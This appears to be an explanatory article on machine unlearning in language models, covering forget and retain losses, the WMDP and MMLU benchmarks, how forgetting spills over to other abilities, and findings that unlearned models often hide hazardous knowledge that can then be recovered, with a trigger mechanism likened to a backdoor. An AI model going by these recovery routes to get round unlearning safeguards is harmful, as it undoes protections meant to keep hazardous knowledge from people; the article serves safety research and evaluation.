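# How far forgetting one subject spreads to a language model's other abilities, including code and general chat

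## What does it mean to make a model forget a subject?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses specific knowledge or a specific skill but keeps the rest. Suppose a developer worries that a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has learned too much about dangerous viruses. The developer trains it to forget hazardous virology and puts it back online. A user then asks it to explain how vaccines produce immunity, write a Python script that renames a folder of photos, and suggest what to cook for six people.

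The developer wanted none of those answers to change. If the vaccine answer is now wrong, or the script no longer runs, the model has forgotten too much. This loss of ability on material that nobody meant to remove is called spillover. Vaccines belong to a neighbouring domain, which shares content and vocabulary with the forgotten subject. The script and the dinner plan are out-of-domain tasks with no evident link to virology, so damage there would be more surprising.

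Forgetting can also be incomplete. A model that no longer answers a hazardous question in plain English might still answer it in Portuguese or within a short story. Papers often call this leakage, though some also use that word for spillover. A model can have both faults at once, giving bad answers about vaccines while still revealing hazardous virology when a question is reworded, so developers have to check for each separately.

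Cao and Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015, according to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026). Most early work served privacy law, for cases where a person asks a company to delete their data after the company has already trained a model on it. Researchers turned to hazardous subjects later. Most experiments on those subjects use open models of roughly 7 to 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets). These models are weaker than the strongest current systems, so the results may not carry over.

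### The forget set, the retain set and the objective

In most of these experiments unlearning is fine-tuning, that is, further training of a finished model, with an unusual goal. The developer supplies two collections of text. The forget set holds examples of what should go, and the retain set holds examples that keep other abilities in place. The training process then adjusts the weights to lower a single number, the loss:

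$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. The retain loss is low when the model still does well on the retain set, or when it stays close to the original model. The weight α sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. Raising α makes the edit more cautious, which may leave the subject partly intact, while lowering it removes the subject more thoroughly but may damage other abilities.

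*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists two common retain losses. One is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, $-\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$. Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to text y after prompt x, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The other measures how much the model's predictions on the retain set differ from the original model's.

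Researchers have to choose samples of text for both the forget set and the retain set. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built their biology forget set from papers on PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For cybersecurity, they searched the code-sharing site GitHub for offensive topics, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10, and kept those that scored at least 9. They also gathered general biology papers and general computing texts as retain sets, but used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead. Their method worked better when the retain text was quite unlike the forget text, because similar text risked teaching the forgotten material back. The objective therefore did not specifically require the model to keep related knowledge such as introductory virology. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*,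 a survey of the field, conclude that the construction of the target and the retained data both affect the results that papers report.

### Three forget losses

A language model learns by raising the probability it gives to the next word of its training text. Gradient ascent (GA) runs this in reverse on the forget set. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$$

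The loss is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each forget-set text, and training pushes it down. The logarithm is −0.7 at a probability of 0.5, −4.6 at 0.01 and −9.2 at 0.0001, and it has no lower limit. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss long after the model has stopped producing the text. Zhang and colleagues use a toy classifier to show that an already forgotten example keeps moving the weights by about as much with each further step.

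They proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) as a repair. It comes from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. NPO drops the better answers and treats the forget set as a pile of worse ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

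Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, so r is the text's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. It starts at 1. As r falls towards 0, the loss also falls towards 0 and cannot go below it.

NPO's push also fades as the text becomes less probable. Differentiating the formula gives the GA gradient multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. With β = 1, this multiplier starts at 1 and drops to about 0.02 once the text has a hundredth of its original probability. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.77 at the same point. As β approaches 0, the multiplier approaches 1 and NPO becomes GA, as Zhang and colleagues prove. The developer still has to decide when to stop NPO, because neither NPO nor GA gives the model a definite state to settle into, as Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *UNDIAL*.

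Li and colleagues took another route with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which works on the inside of the model instead of on its output. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer every token (a word or piece of a word) has a list of numbers attached to it, its activations. RMU picks one layer and one random direction **u**, which stays fixed throughout training, and lowers

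$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\cdot\mathbf{u}\right\|^2\right]$$

where $L_f$ is the number of tokens in the text, $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activation at token t in the model under training, and c is a scale. Whatever the hazardous text is about, its activations should land on the same arbitrary point, usually a much larger one than normal, and the later layers then have trouble processing them. The retain loss has the same shape with a different destination: on retain text, the activations should match those of a frozen copy of the original model.

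Li and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model. For Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they chose layer 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. For the larger Yi-34B, they chose layer 15, c = 300 and α = 350. In both models, only the chosen layer and the two before it change.

Researchers disagree about whether these methods remove knowledge. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning methods, associates gradient ascent (GA) with methods that aim at true removal. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, classify GA and NPO as output suppression and RMU as obfuscation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU, which changes three layers, may obfuscate knowledge more than it unlearns it. The formulas support the sceptics, because GA and NPO measure how likely certain texts are, RMU measures where certain activations lie, and none of them measures whether the information is still in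 the weights.

### WMDP, MMLU and perplexity

The usual forgetting target is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues published along with RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote them at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The paper's sample question is about which mutation often appears in one stretch of the poliovirus genome when laboratories grow the virus in cultured cells. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, and researchers usually count a drop to about that level as success.

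Li and colleagues based the questions on knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of the truly dangerous material, but left out instructions for making weapons. Experts removed anything sensitive. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is weaker evidence that a model could help, because it may know the facts without being able to combine them into a working plan.

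Researchers usually check whether a model has kept its other knowledge with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam over 57 subjects, including college biology, international law and high school physics. Here is an invented example of an easy question: which part of a cell produces most of its energy, the nucleus, the ribosome, the mitochondrion or the membrane? Li and colleagues use this fact about mitochondria as their example of biology worth keeping. Researchers typically claim success when WMDP accuracy has dropped to near chance and MMLU accuracy has barely moved, though an MMLU average can hide some damage.

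Neither exam asks a model to write anything. For that, researchers often turn to perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of N tokens before seeing it. Take a text of four tokens to which a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as unsure as if it had to pick among four equally likely words. If unlearning cuts each probability to 1/20, the perplexity rises to 20.

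A rise in perplexity on the forget set is intended, and gradient ascent produces it by construction, but a rise on ordinary prose is a sign of damage. Perplexity can mislead when researchers measure it on the model's own output, because a model stuck repeating one phrase produces very predictable text, which has low perplexity. Dong and colleagues report perplexity alongside a separate score for repetition.

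### Documents, subjects, skills and behaviours

Developers may want a model to forget quite different things. The simplest target is a set of documents, such as one novel or one patient's records, because the developer can define it by listing the files.

There is no complete list of the text that teaches a model a subject. Hazardous virology, for example, is scattered through journal articles, textbooks and forum posts, mixed with material that nobody objects to, and the forget set is only a sample of it. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the removal of particular examples "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for cases where the removal must generalise from the examples to the whole concept behind them. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic about removing whole concepts. They argue that one can remove discrete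 items from a dataset before training, but that no comparable operation exists for a pattern that a model has learned from many items, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule.

Skills are even harder to define. A model that can code can write programs that appear nowhere in its training data, so deleting particular programs does not obviously delete the skill. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general capabilities from their definition for a similar reason. They give the example of edge detection in images, which may arise from so many different training examples that no natural subset corresponds to it. Coding looks similar. Yoon and colleagues describe a model trained on a mathematical reasoning dataset that its developer had no right to use. After "unlearning", the model might fail every question in that dataset and still be better at mathematics for having trained on it.

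The last kind of target is a behaviour, meaning how a model responds more than what it knows. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), another survey, describes work that uses unlearning to suppress harmful replies, training only on examples of such replies. A developer could also target refusal, to stop a model from turning down harmless requests. In this literature, though, refusal is more often a substitute for forgetting, with the developer training the model to answer "I don't know" whenever virology comes up. Yoon and colleagues class that as a change in when the model abstains, and it gives no assurance that the model has lost its knowledge of virology.

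### The model that never learned it

For documents, everyone can at least state what perfect success would be. Call the full training data D, the forget set S and the training procedure A. The ideal is A(D∖S), a model trained from scratch on everything except S. Training involves chance (random starting weights, a random order of examples), so the formal definition compares distributions over models. With U for the unlearning procedure, it requires

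$$\text{Dist}\big(U(A(D),S),\; A(D\setminus S)\big) \le \tau$$

for some chosen measure of distance and some tolerance τ. Retraining a large model for every deletion is usually far too expensive, which is why anyone bothers with unlearning, but the standard itself is clear.

Comparing an unlearned model with one retrained without the deleted data also shows how much of a drop in accuracy is spillover. Triantafillou and colleagues borrow a quantity called cross-influence, which is the chance that a model answers question j correctly when example i was in the training data, minus the chance when it was not. Suppose that 80% of models trained with a certain paper get a vaccine question right, and 70% of models trained without it do. Deleting the paper should then lower accuracy on that question by ten points. If unlearning lowers it by thirty, the other twenty are spillover. If other documents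 cover the same ground, the retrained model still knows the content of the deleted paper, so a correctly unlearned model should know it too.

The natural extension to a subject is to replace S with the set of all training examples that convey the subject. Triantafillou and colleagues sketch this extension but concede that specifying that set may be impossible in practice. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses a similar reference, an "oracle model" trained on data from which a perfect filter has removed everything directly related to the unwanted capability. Developers who filter their pretraining data are trying to build something like it from the start. However, it can be unclear what counts as directly related. For example, a review article on vaccine design may explain how a virus enters a cell. Models trained with and without that article will probably differ on vaccines,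 and both have some claim to be the ideal.

*Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) says it is often hard to tell which examples fall inside the target, partly because facts imply one another. Yoon and colleagues think where to draw the line is a policy decision. Someone who wants a model to forget bomb-making must choose whether to block only step-by-step instructions or broadly relevant chemistry as well, and that choice cannot be derived from the data. Building WMDP involved such decisions. Li and colleagues focused mostly on offensive knowledge, reasoning that removing defensive knowledge such as biosafety protocols could hurt legitimate users. They included 228 questions on viral vectors even though research on these has medical benefits, such as in gene therapy. They left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they were unsure that the safety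 gain would justify the loss of general ability.

Even once the boundary of the forgotten subject is set, people disagree about what should happen to abilities just outside it. Yoon and colleagues argue that if a model that never saw the hazardous papers would also be worse at vaccines, the unlearned model should be worse at them too. They say a method that preserves the ability may be very useful but should be called something else. Safety work tends to start instead from what the model should keep. The *Machine Unlearning* survey lists two requirements, locality (changes stay confined to the target) and utility (performance on unrelated tasks stays largely intact). Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same drop on vaccine questions is correct behaviour or damage.

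The retrained model is also a weak safety ideal because it may still be dangerous. Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks for this reason. A model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still draw something that looks like him, because these models are good at generalising beyond their data. Similarly, a model could match the ideal and still piece together a hazardous protocol from ordinary biology. Yoon and colleagues accept this, but reply that a developer who wants silence on a topic regardless of the training data is pursuing a different objective. That is a fair point about vocabulary, but the developer still has to decide how much loss of vaccine knowledge is acceptable.

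In practice, researchers almost never have the reference model. Those who work on large pretrained models often don't control the training data, and Triantafillou and colleagues note that the forget set may not even have been part of it. Without the reference model, researchers who measure a drop in performance on a neighbouring domain can't separate the drop that any removal of the subject would have caused from the extra damage done by their particular method. This is much less of a problem for abilities far from the subject. A model that had never read any hazardous virology should still be able to rename photos and plan a dinner, so if those abilities suffer, the method is at fault on either view.

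## Why would forgetting one subject affect another?

A language model uses the same weights to answer a question about poliovirus, write a Python script and plan a dinner. Training that changes those weights to make its virology answers worse can therefore also make its code worse.

*Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (Chang and Lee, 2025) uses "When was J. K. Rowling born?" as an example of a question to forget. Training lowers the forget loss by making the right answer less probable. It can do this by removing the fact, or by making the model worse at giving dates after the words "When was". In the second case, the model also gets worse at saying when Nelson Mandela was born.

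### One step of unlearning

A little calculus shows when a single training step will do this kind of damage. Write $L_B$ for the model's prediction loss on some other domain B, such as Python. Its gradient $g_B$ is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which $L_B$ rises fastest. Let $g_F$ and $g_R$ be the gradients of the same kind of loss on the forget set and the retain set. Gradient ascent with a retain term then changes the weights θ to

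$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\,(g_F - \alpha\, g_R)$$

where η is the size of the step and α is the weight on the retain loss. The step makes the model worse on the forget set and better on the retain set.

For a small step, the change in $L_B$ is roughly its gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

$$\Delta L_B \approx \eta\,(g_F\cdot g_B - \alpha\, g_R\cdot g_B)$$

The dot product $g_F\cdot g_B$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. A positive $\Delta L_B$ means the model now predicts Python worse.

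Suppose a model has only two weights, with $g_F = (1, 0)$, $g_B = (0.6, 0.8)$, $g_R = (0, 1)$ and η = 0.1. The overlap between the forget set and B is 0.6, so without a retain term (α = 0) the loss on B rises by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The overlap between the retain set and B is 0.8, so setting α = 0.5 reduces the rise to 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.02, and α = 0.75 reduces it to zero.

The retain term only helps B if its gradient overlaps with B's. For example, with a third weight, the gradients could be $g_F = (1, 0, 0)$, $g_R = (0, 1, 0)$ and $g_B = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. B's overlap with the forget set is still 0.6, but its overlap with the retain set is zero, so the loss on B rises by 0.06 whatever the value of α. A retain set of encyclopaedia articles might therefore protect ordinary prose but not code.

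Forgetting and retention conflict wherever $g_F\cdot g_B$ is positive for an ability worth keeping. Some overlap is likely even between distant subjects, because all text draws on grammar, common words and general features of the model. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, try to filter out these common representations before computing the unlearning update, which would otherwise damage them along with the target.

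The same algebra applies to the other forget losses. NPO's multiplier starts at 1, so its first step is identical to gradient ascent's. For RMU, $g_F$ becomes the direction that lowers RMU's forget loss.

### Where the approximation fails

The formula describes one small step, but unlearning takes many, and the gradients change along the way. When Chang and Lee ran gradient ascent on a set of similarly worded questions, the gradients grew longer as training went on, so later steps could do more damage than the initial overlap would suggest.

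A trained model poses another difficulty. Pretraining has already lowered the loss on ordinary text, so the average gradient on a broad domain such as Python may be close to zero. The formula then predicts almost no damage. What matters in that case is the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move:

$$\Delta L_B \approx g_B\cdot\Delta\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H_B\,\Delta\theta$$

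Here $\Delta\theta$ is the total change in the weights and the matrix $H_B$ holds the second derivatives of the loss. Suppose $g_B$ is zero and the curvature along the direction of the weight change is 2. A move of 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.01. Ten such moves in the same direction add up to 1.0 and raise the loss by 1.0, a hundred times as much. A developer who checks the model's Python after the first move could therefore find nothing wrong and still have a model that writes bad code after the tenth.

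The average gradient can also be near zero because large gradients on individual questions cancel out. One step might then make the model worse on some Python problems and better on others, with little change on average.

The retain term has a similar weakness at the start. Some retain losses, including RMU's, measure the distance from the original model. Their gradient is exactly zero before the first step, because the model being trained is still identical to the original, so they begin to protect other abilities only after the weights have moved.

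Finally, the formula predicts changes in loss rather than the wrong answers that users notice. A small rise in loss might change no answers, or it might change many if the model was almost undecided on them.

### What happens inside unlearned models

The calculus also does not show what a finished model will look like. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written during a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, examined publicly released models that developers had made to unlearn WMDP-cyber, the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Each layer of a model contains small units called neurons. A neuron has an activation, which depends on the text, and it adds that activation multiplied by a fixed list of numbers to the model's running computation. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons in each unlearned model with the same neurons in the original.

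There were 23 such models, according to the news site Infobae. Their accuracy on the usual multiple-choice test had dropped towards chance, while their general performance held up. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers, instead of asking it to pick a letter. In 14 of the 23, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had got right. They conclude that most of the methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. They could also recover seemingly lost answers from some of the models.

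Unlearning did not necessarily remove the information from the other nine models. It can disrupt a computation so badly that the correct answer no longer ranks first, even though much of the information is still in the weights.

Shone and Dunlap found two main ways the models came to fail the test. In one, cybersecurity text causes noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer. The noise comes from certain neurons, which Infobae reports fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on such text than they did before unlearning, but stay weak on other text. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger in the input that changes how a model behaves. The methods that score best on the standard test work this way.

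The other is late suppression, in which the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the output. Infobae lists four methods that do this: gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO) and TAR (a method designed to make forgetting harder to undo). *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, adds that the neurons involved were already active on all kinds of text. Unlearning made them 3 to 50 times more active, and up to hundreds of times more active with TAR.

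These mechanisms should produce different spillover. Consider a neuron with an activation of 0.1 on all text. If unlearning raises it to 5 on cybersecurity text and leaves it at 0.1 elsewhere, a question about malware gets a large burst of noise and a recipe gets none. Now consider a neuron with an activation of 2 on all text. If unlearning multiplies that by ten, both the malware question and the recipe get the extra 18. (The activations are invented, but both multipliers lie within the reported ranges.)

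With triggered noise, the damage depends on what sets off the trigger. Ordinary chat should be mostly unaffected, but a beginner's guide to firewalls might not be, because it shares so much vocabulary with an attack manual. An answer that sets off the noise could be badly wrong instead of slightly worse. Late suppression should cause some damage almost everywhere, and Infobae reports that the damage does extend to text outside cybersecurity.

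The choice of retain set probably affects how broad the trigger is. RMU uses Wikipedia text as its retain set, so the model only has to separate offensive security material from encyclopaedia prose, and training does not penalize it for treating the firewall guide as offensive. RMU's objective also comes close to training the model to produce noise when triggered, since it disturbs activations on hazardous text but not on retain text. A commenter in an online discussion of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* had already described RMU as roughly a rule to produce noise if the text looks harmful and behave normally otherwise.

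Late suppression has a parallel in classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found that many unlearning methods leave a classifier's hidden features almost as informative as before and mainly break the link between those features and the final layer. They also show that, under an idealised assumption about the original model, changing only the final layer can bring accuracy on the forgotten data close to zero and preserve accuracy on the rest. So a late change doesn't have to cause spillover. But a classifier has a separate output for each class, so a developer can disable one without touching the others, whereas a language model has no output reserved for a subject such as cybersecurity. It uses the same words to explain a port scan and a train timetable, which may be why late suppression spreads further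 in language models.

These results come from open models and don't cover any of Anthropic's commercial systems. 凤凰网 reports that one tested model has about 460,000 neurons, which is typical of models with around 8 billion parameters. Infobae notes that the study did not measure whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack.

### Would real erasure score worse?

Shone and Dunlap suggest that a method that erased hazardous knowledge might do worse on today's tests than one that only hides it. According to Infobae's summary of the argument, knowledge of cyberattacks may be connected to other topics inside the model, so removing it could also damage information that nobody meant to remove. A method that only blocks access to the knowledge can lower WMDP accuracy and keep MMLU accuracy steady without disrupting those connections.

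Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), gives an example of such a connection. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, one neuron adds the word "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Disabling that neuron to make the model forget the tool could also weaken its answer about the Bible, even though the two subjects are unrelated except for a shared word in the answer.

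Facts also depend on many neurons. 凤凰网 reports that Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove each of 15 facts, out of 18 tested. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so changing them could also damage the model's knowledge of those concepts. When the researchers intervened on the neurons that help recall Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead. If spillover takes this form, users would see a confident, plausible mistake, which is harder to notice than gibberish.

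Shone and Dunlap, however, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Knowledge in these models may therefore be less tangled than earlier research on neurons implied, and careful removal may be more feasible. But the "John" neuron contributes a single concept and is still used for two distant subjects, so this finding doesn't rule out spillover.

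The claim about test scores is still a conjecture. Testing it properly would require a reference model that never learned the subject, which researchers almost never have. Shone and Dunlap doubt that a trained model can completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that is missing from the forget set, and they propose separating hazardous information during the model's initial training.

### Same subject or same form?

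The formula contains no variable for topic. Only the overlap of gradients matters, and questions on different topics can overlap if they call for the same kind of answer. Most people would expect unlearning virology to damage a model's knowledge of vaccines more than its knowledge of cookery. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* (2026) also links the damage to topic, attributing spillover to features that retained examples share with the forget set from pretraining, or to a strong similarity in meaning. How quickly the damage fades as topics become less related has to be measured.

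Chang and Lee set out to compare the two kinds of similarity. They made Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, forget ten famous people, using 150 questions and answers about them. They then tested it on three sets of questions that it should still have been able to answer:

- 150 questions about people in the same profession. If the target is Rowling, one might ask on which river Mark Twain worked as a steamboat pilot.
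- 182 questions about people with close links to the targets, such as Emma Watson, who starred in the Harry Potter films. The Wikipedia pages of the two people had to link to each other.
- 212 questions with similar wording about other people, such as when Nelson Mandela was born.

To measure similarity of wording, they had another language model, GPT-4o, replace names, dates and titles with a placeholder. They then counted the edits needed to turn one question into another:

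$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer question}}$$

Chang and Lee measured how similar two questions were by counting the character edits needed to turn one into the other. They call this measure syntactic, although it does not analyse grammar. Turning "When was X born?" (16 characters) into "Where was X born?" (17 characters) takes two edits, so their similarity is 1 − 2/17, or about 0.88. They treated questions as similar at 0.75 or above and as different at 0.4 or below. All the questions in the two topical sets had to be different in wording from those in the forget set.

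Chang and Lee tried four methods without a retain term and tuned each to a similar level of forgetting. The methods were GA, NPO, training the model to reply "I don't know", and DPO, a form of preference training that rewards such refusals over the original answers. They scored the model's answers from 0 to 1 by averaging four measures, including overlap with the correct words and the probability of the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of its original score that the model lost on each set, calculated from their scores.

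| Method | Same profession | Linked people | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 42.9% | 42.3% | 51.3% |
| NPO | 42.8% | 42.8% | 51.9% |
| "I don't know" training | 73.9% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| DPO | 70.0% | 76.0% | 82.5% |

Questions close to the targets in both wording and topic lost the most. Among the other sets, similarly worded questions lost the most under every method, though the margin over the next worst set ranged from about 3 to 9 percentage points. Losses were large in every set. Without a set of questions far from the targets in both wording and topic, it is hard to know how much of the 42% loss under GA came from topical closeness and how much from general damage to the model.

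When Chang and Lee had the questions paraphrased, the difference between the groups shrank but remained, whereas it should have disappeared if exact wording were the only cause. Under GA, the similarly worded group now lost 55.8% and the differently worded group 49.3%. Their final scores were almost equal, at 0.310 and 0.313, so the remaining gap came from the similarly worded group's higher starting score. "When was Mandela born?" and "What is Mandela's date of birth?" are worded differently but ask for the same kind of fact, which may be partly why the questions overlap.

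Chang and Lee repeated the experiment on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, with a 7-billion-parameter model. Their printed scores do not support their claim that similarly worded questions again lost more. Under GA, questions about other invented authors lost 41.9% and similarly worded ones lost 35.2%. Questions about other invented authors also lost more under DPO and "I don't know" training, and the two groups were level under NPO. Each group had only 34 questions.

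They also report that scores fell more on similarly worded questions about companies, products and creative works than on those about people, even though the targets were people. This result deserves little weight until someone checks it, because the printed scores for GA and NPO are identical in all four non-human categories, which looks like a copying error. If it holds, it would be striking evidence that the form of a question matters more than its topic in how forgetting spreads.

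Their gradient analysis doesn't settle the matter either. During gradient ascent, gradients on similarly worded questions grew longer faster than those on differently worded ones, but overlap also depends on the angle between gradients. Two long gradients at right angles have no overlap. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) offers more direct support. It finds that when forgotten content returns after harmless further training, similar syntax drives this more than a shared topic does, and it links the effect to alignment in both internal representations and gradients. The dot product of two gradients is the same in either order, so text whose gradients align with those of the forgotten material should be both more likely to be affected by the forgetting and more likely to bring the material back.

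Changing the retain set gives another test of the overlap account. Chang and Lee combined GA with an ordinary training loss on each of their three sets in turn. On similarly worded questions, the model scored 0.375 without a retain set, 0.535 with a retain set of similarly worded questions, 0.287 with one about linked people, and 0.239 with one about people in the same profession. The similarly worded retain set did not protect questions about linked people, on which the model scored 0.362, compared with 0.411 without a retain set. It also made little difference with NPO, where adding the same retain loss raised the score on similarly worded questions from 0.370 to 0.374. Averaged over all four methods, a similarly worded retain set protected similarly worded questions better than the other sets did, by 14.7 percentage points with the ordinary training loss and 7.35 with a loss that keeps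 the model close to the original.

The evidence that forgetting spreads by form more than by topic thus comes mainly from tests with one 8-billion-parameter model and ten famous people. Chang and Lee did not test hazardous subjects, where the forget set often consists of long passages rather than short questions. If form matters there too, a model trained to forget virology using research papers might get worse at scientific prose in general, including papers on crop yields, and an evaluator who asked only about viruses and vaccines would miss the damage.

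## Can standard benchmarks detect the damage?

In 2024 Li and colleagues presented RMU as a method that removes hazardous knowledge and keeps general ability. Their main evidence was accuracy on WMDP and MMLU. On Zephyr-7B, RMU cut accuracy on the biology part of WMDP from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the cybersecurity part from 44.0% to 28.2%. MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, and the score on a test of chat quality barely changed. The three older methods they tried on the same model lowered WMDP accuracy less and MMLU accuracy more. SCRUB, which lowered biology accuracy the most of the three, left it at 43.8% and reduced MMLU accuracy by about 7 points.

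The same paper also gives results for the four MMLU subjects closest to the forgotten ones. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after RMU for three open models.

| | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
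| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |

Two of the three models fell to about chance on virology, and all three lost at least 20 points on computer security. They mostly kept their scores on college biology and college computer science. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU unlearns too much and attribute this partly to using Wikipedia text as the retain set.

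### How an average hides a lost subject

MMLU's overall score averages over all its questions, so each subject counts in proportion to its size:

$$\Delta_{\text{MMLU}} = \sum_s \frac{n_s}{N}\,\Delta_s$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of questions in subject s, N is the total number of questions and $\Delta_s$ is the change in accuracy on that subject. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, and 166 of them are on virology. Zephyr's 52.4% corresponds to 87 right answers out of 166. A fall of 45 points on virology would lower overall accuracy by 45 × 166/14,042, or about 0.5 points. If the average gave each of the 57 subjects equal weight, the fall would still lower it by only 0.8 points.

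Zephyr answered 44 fewer virology questions correctly afterwards, which is 0.3 points of MMLU. Even if it had got every virology question wrong, the total would have dropped by only 0.6 points.

Across the four subjects in the table, Zephyr answered 72 fewer questions correctly, which lowered its overall score by about 0.5 points. These subjects make up less than 4% of the exam but account for roughly half of the one-point fall. The other half comes from the remaining 53 subjects, where Zephyr answered about 70 fewer questions correctly out of more than 13,500.

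A developer can avoid the averaging by reading each subject's score separately, but many papers report only the overall scores. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, reviewed 72 papers on language-model unlearning from that year. They found that 82% judged success with one set of questions about the forgotten material and a separate set about everything else, and that some papers used WMDP alone.

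Researchers also often choose unlearning settings that lower WMDP scores a lot and MMLU scores very little, so a good MMLU score is partly a result of that choice. A developer who tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the best MMLU score may simply have found the one whose damage falls where MMLU has few questions.

### Harmless questions next to the forgotten subject

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) addresses that gap with WMDP++, a benchmark that adds 100 boundary questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity, all harmless but close in content to the hazardous ones. The language model GPT-5.2 sorted the WMDP questions into 25 categories per domain and then wrote four safe questions for each category.

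They tested RMU, NPO, SimNPO, ELM and OrthoGrad on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) trains a model to avoid words that it associates with expertise in the subject. OrthoGrad removes the part of each forgetting step that overlaps with gradients from a small retain set.

The tables give accuracy in per cent, and guessing scores 25%. "Related subjects" are MMLU's high-school and college subjects in the same field.

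**Biology**

| Model | Method | WMDP | MMLU | Related subjects | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 69.1 | 60.1 | 74.7 | 100 |
| | RMU | 25.0 | 40.2 | 37.9 | 26 |
| | ELM | 33.2 | 53.9 | 66.3 | 48 |
| | NPO | 29.5 | 49.0 | 54.2 | 36 |
| | SimNPO | 26.1 | 37.1 | 41.9 | 29 |
| | OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 53.8 | 62.1 | 38 |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 65.9 | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
| | RMU | 31.7 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 47 |
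| | ELM | 26.6 | 52.8 | 46.3 | 28 |
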